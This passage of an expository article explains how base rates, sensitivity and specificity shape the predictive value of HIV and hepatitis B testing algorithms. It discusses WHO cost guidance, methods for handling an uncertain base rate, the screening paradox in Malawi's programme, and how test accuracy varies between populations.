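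Besides its price, a third test brings the work of training, quality checks, procurement and stock control, according to Patel and colleagues. WHO's *Prioritizing Low-Cost and Effective Differentiated HIV Testing Services*, a set of answers for countries facing the 2025 cuts in international funding, says that dropping the third test would save little and recommends a cheaper first test instead. In the 2024 figures, at a base rate of 1%, dropping the third test saves $1,632 per 100,000 people, while a first test that costs 10 cents less saves about $10,200.

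The rule appears not to have changed since. In January, WHO (2026) updated its advice on HIV treatment, mother-to-child transmission and tuberculosis. WHO (2026) also announced new guidance for the international AIDS conference in July, on long-acting treatment, preventive drugs and surveillance. The base rate has probably kept falling. The 2019 brief reported about 4.3 million adults in sub-Saharan Africa with undiagnosed HIV in 2018, and Ruffner (2026), in *HIV self-testing and the global diagnostic gap*, gives 2.6 million people for 2025.

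### When the base rate is uncertain

Few conditions have been counted as carefully as HIV. A clinic without good figures can estimate the base rate from its own first tests, but it has to allow for false positives:

base rate = [share positive − (1 − specificity)] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

When a condition is rare, a small error in the test's specificity causes a large error in the estimated base rate. In the Nigerian survey, 2.5% of people were positive on the first test. The formula gives a base rate of 1.4% with the specificity of 98.9% that the survey later established, but 0.5% with the official minimum of 98%.

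The exact base rate often doesn't matter. For the HIV tests, three positives is the right number to require at any base rate between 0.08% and 3.9%, so a programme that doesn't know whether its rate is 0.5% or 3% can use the same rule either way. Repeating the calculation across the plausible rates to see whether the decision changes is a simple form of sensitivity analysis. If the decision does change, the programme can pay for the extra test or for a better estimate, whichever is cheaper.

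A doctor deciding about one patient can also use the average of the plausible base rates. Suppose 1% and 7% seem equally likely. Two positives then have a predictive value of 99.0%, the same as for a known base rate of 4%. Averaging the predictive values for the two base rates, 96.1% and 99.5%, would give 97.8%, which is too low because two positives are evidence for the higher base rate. A national programme should be more careful with the average. If the true base rate is 1%, then 3.9% of its diagnoses will be wrong, however many people it tests.

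In *Interpreting PPV and NPV of Diagnostic Tests with Uncertain Prevalence*, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2024) propose a method for cases where nobody can say how likely each base rate is. The user chooses the largest acceptable error in the predictive value, then works out how far the base rate can be from its best estimate before the error exceeds that limit. They call this distance the robustness of the estimate. In their example, sensitivity and specificity are both 90% and the best estimate of the base rate is 15%, which gives a predictive value of 61%. If an error of 20 percentage points is acceptable, the base rate can be anywhere from about 7.5% to 22.5%.

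They also find that a deliberately lower estimate of 46% is more robust than 61% once the user accepts errors above 29 points, because the predictive value drops steeply when the base rate is lower than expected and rises only slowly when it is higher. The warning about low base rates is useful, but 46% has no special merit. The two estimates are equally robust when the base rate may be anywhere from 5% to 25%, which gives predictive values from 32% to 75%. Over that range, an estimate of 54%, halfway between the two, would be wrong by at most 21 points.

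A doctor usually needs to know whether to act, which may not require a single robust estimate of the base rate. With an action threshold of 50%, one positive on this test justifies acting only if the base rate is above 10%, so a range of 5% to 25% doesn't settle the decision. After a second independent positive, the probability is 81% at the bottom of the range and 96% at the top. Both are above the threshold, so the doctor should act and doesn't need a better estimate of the base rate.

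They also suggest that a less specific test may be justified when the condition is rare, because its predictive value varies less with the base rate. This seems more doubtful. If the base rate is between 0.5% and 2% and sensitivity is 90%, the probability that a positive result is correct is 4% to 16% at a specificity of 90%, and 31% to 65% at a specificity of 99%. The first range is narrower only because a positive result from the less specific test provides so little information.

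### Success that lowers the predictive value

Balayla's "screening paradox", in which successful screening makes later positives less reliable, assumes a closed population where the disease becomes rarer. HIV testing shows that positives can become less reliable even without the disease becoming rarer, if people who have been diagnosed stop being tested. Tippett Barr and colleagues report that positivity in Malawi's programme fell from 13.0% in 2008 to 3.1% in 2018. With those figures as base rates, the probability of infection after one positive fell from 88% to 61%. After two positives it fell only from 99.7% to 98.7%, but that put it below the standard.

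Balayla measures the loss by dividing the later predictive value by the earlier one, which gives 0.70 for one positive and 0.99 for two. He describes the result as lower-quality screening, which is misleading because the test produces no more errors per 100,000 people than before. A rule that is right when a programme begins may need an additional test once the programme succeeds, so programmes should recalculate it every few years.

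### When accuracy changes too

Sensitivity and specificity can also differ between groups, which can matter as much as the base rate. With a sensitivity of 99%, the lowest base rate at which two positives give a 99% probability of infection is 1.0% if specificity is 99%, 3.9% if it is 98%, and 8.3% if it is 97%. A drop in specificity from 98% to 97% therefore moves this minimum from below the 5% line to above it.

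Differences of that size are common. *Lessons learnt from assessing and improving accuracy and positive predictive value* (Mpamugo, Iriemenam and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up to the Nigerian survey in which 2,895 adults took the national series of tests at ordinary testing sites. Skilled staff then repeated the series on the same people's blood at the national reference laboratory, where sensitivity and specificity were higher. Parry and colleagues report that specificity ranged from 69% to 100% and sensitivity from 50% to 100% across studies of rapid hepatitis B tests.

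Some of this variation comes from differences among the people tested. Parry and colleagues list other infections, vaccinations and autoimmune antibodies among the causes of false positives, so two groups with the same base rate can have different false positive rates. They add that in people who were positive on the first test, the second may be less accurate than its manufacturer claims.

WHO therefore recommends that each country check its three chosen products together before buying them, to find out how often they give false positives on the same blood samples. Fajardo and colleagues found that only 14 of 45 African policies mentioned the need for this check.
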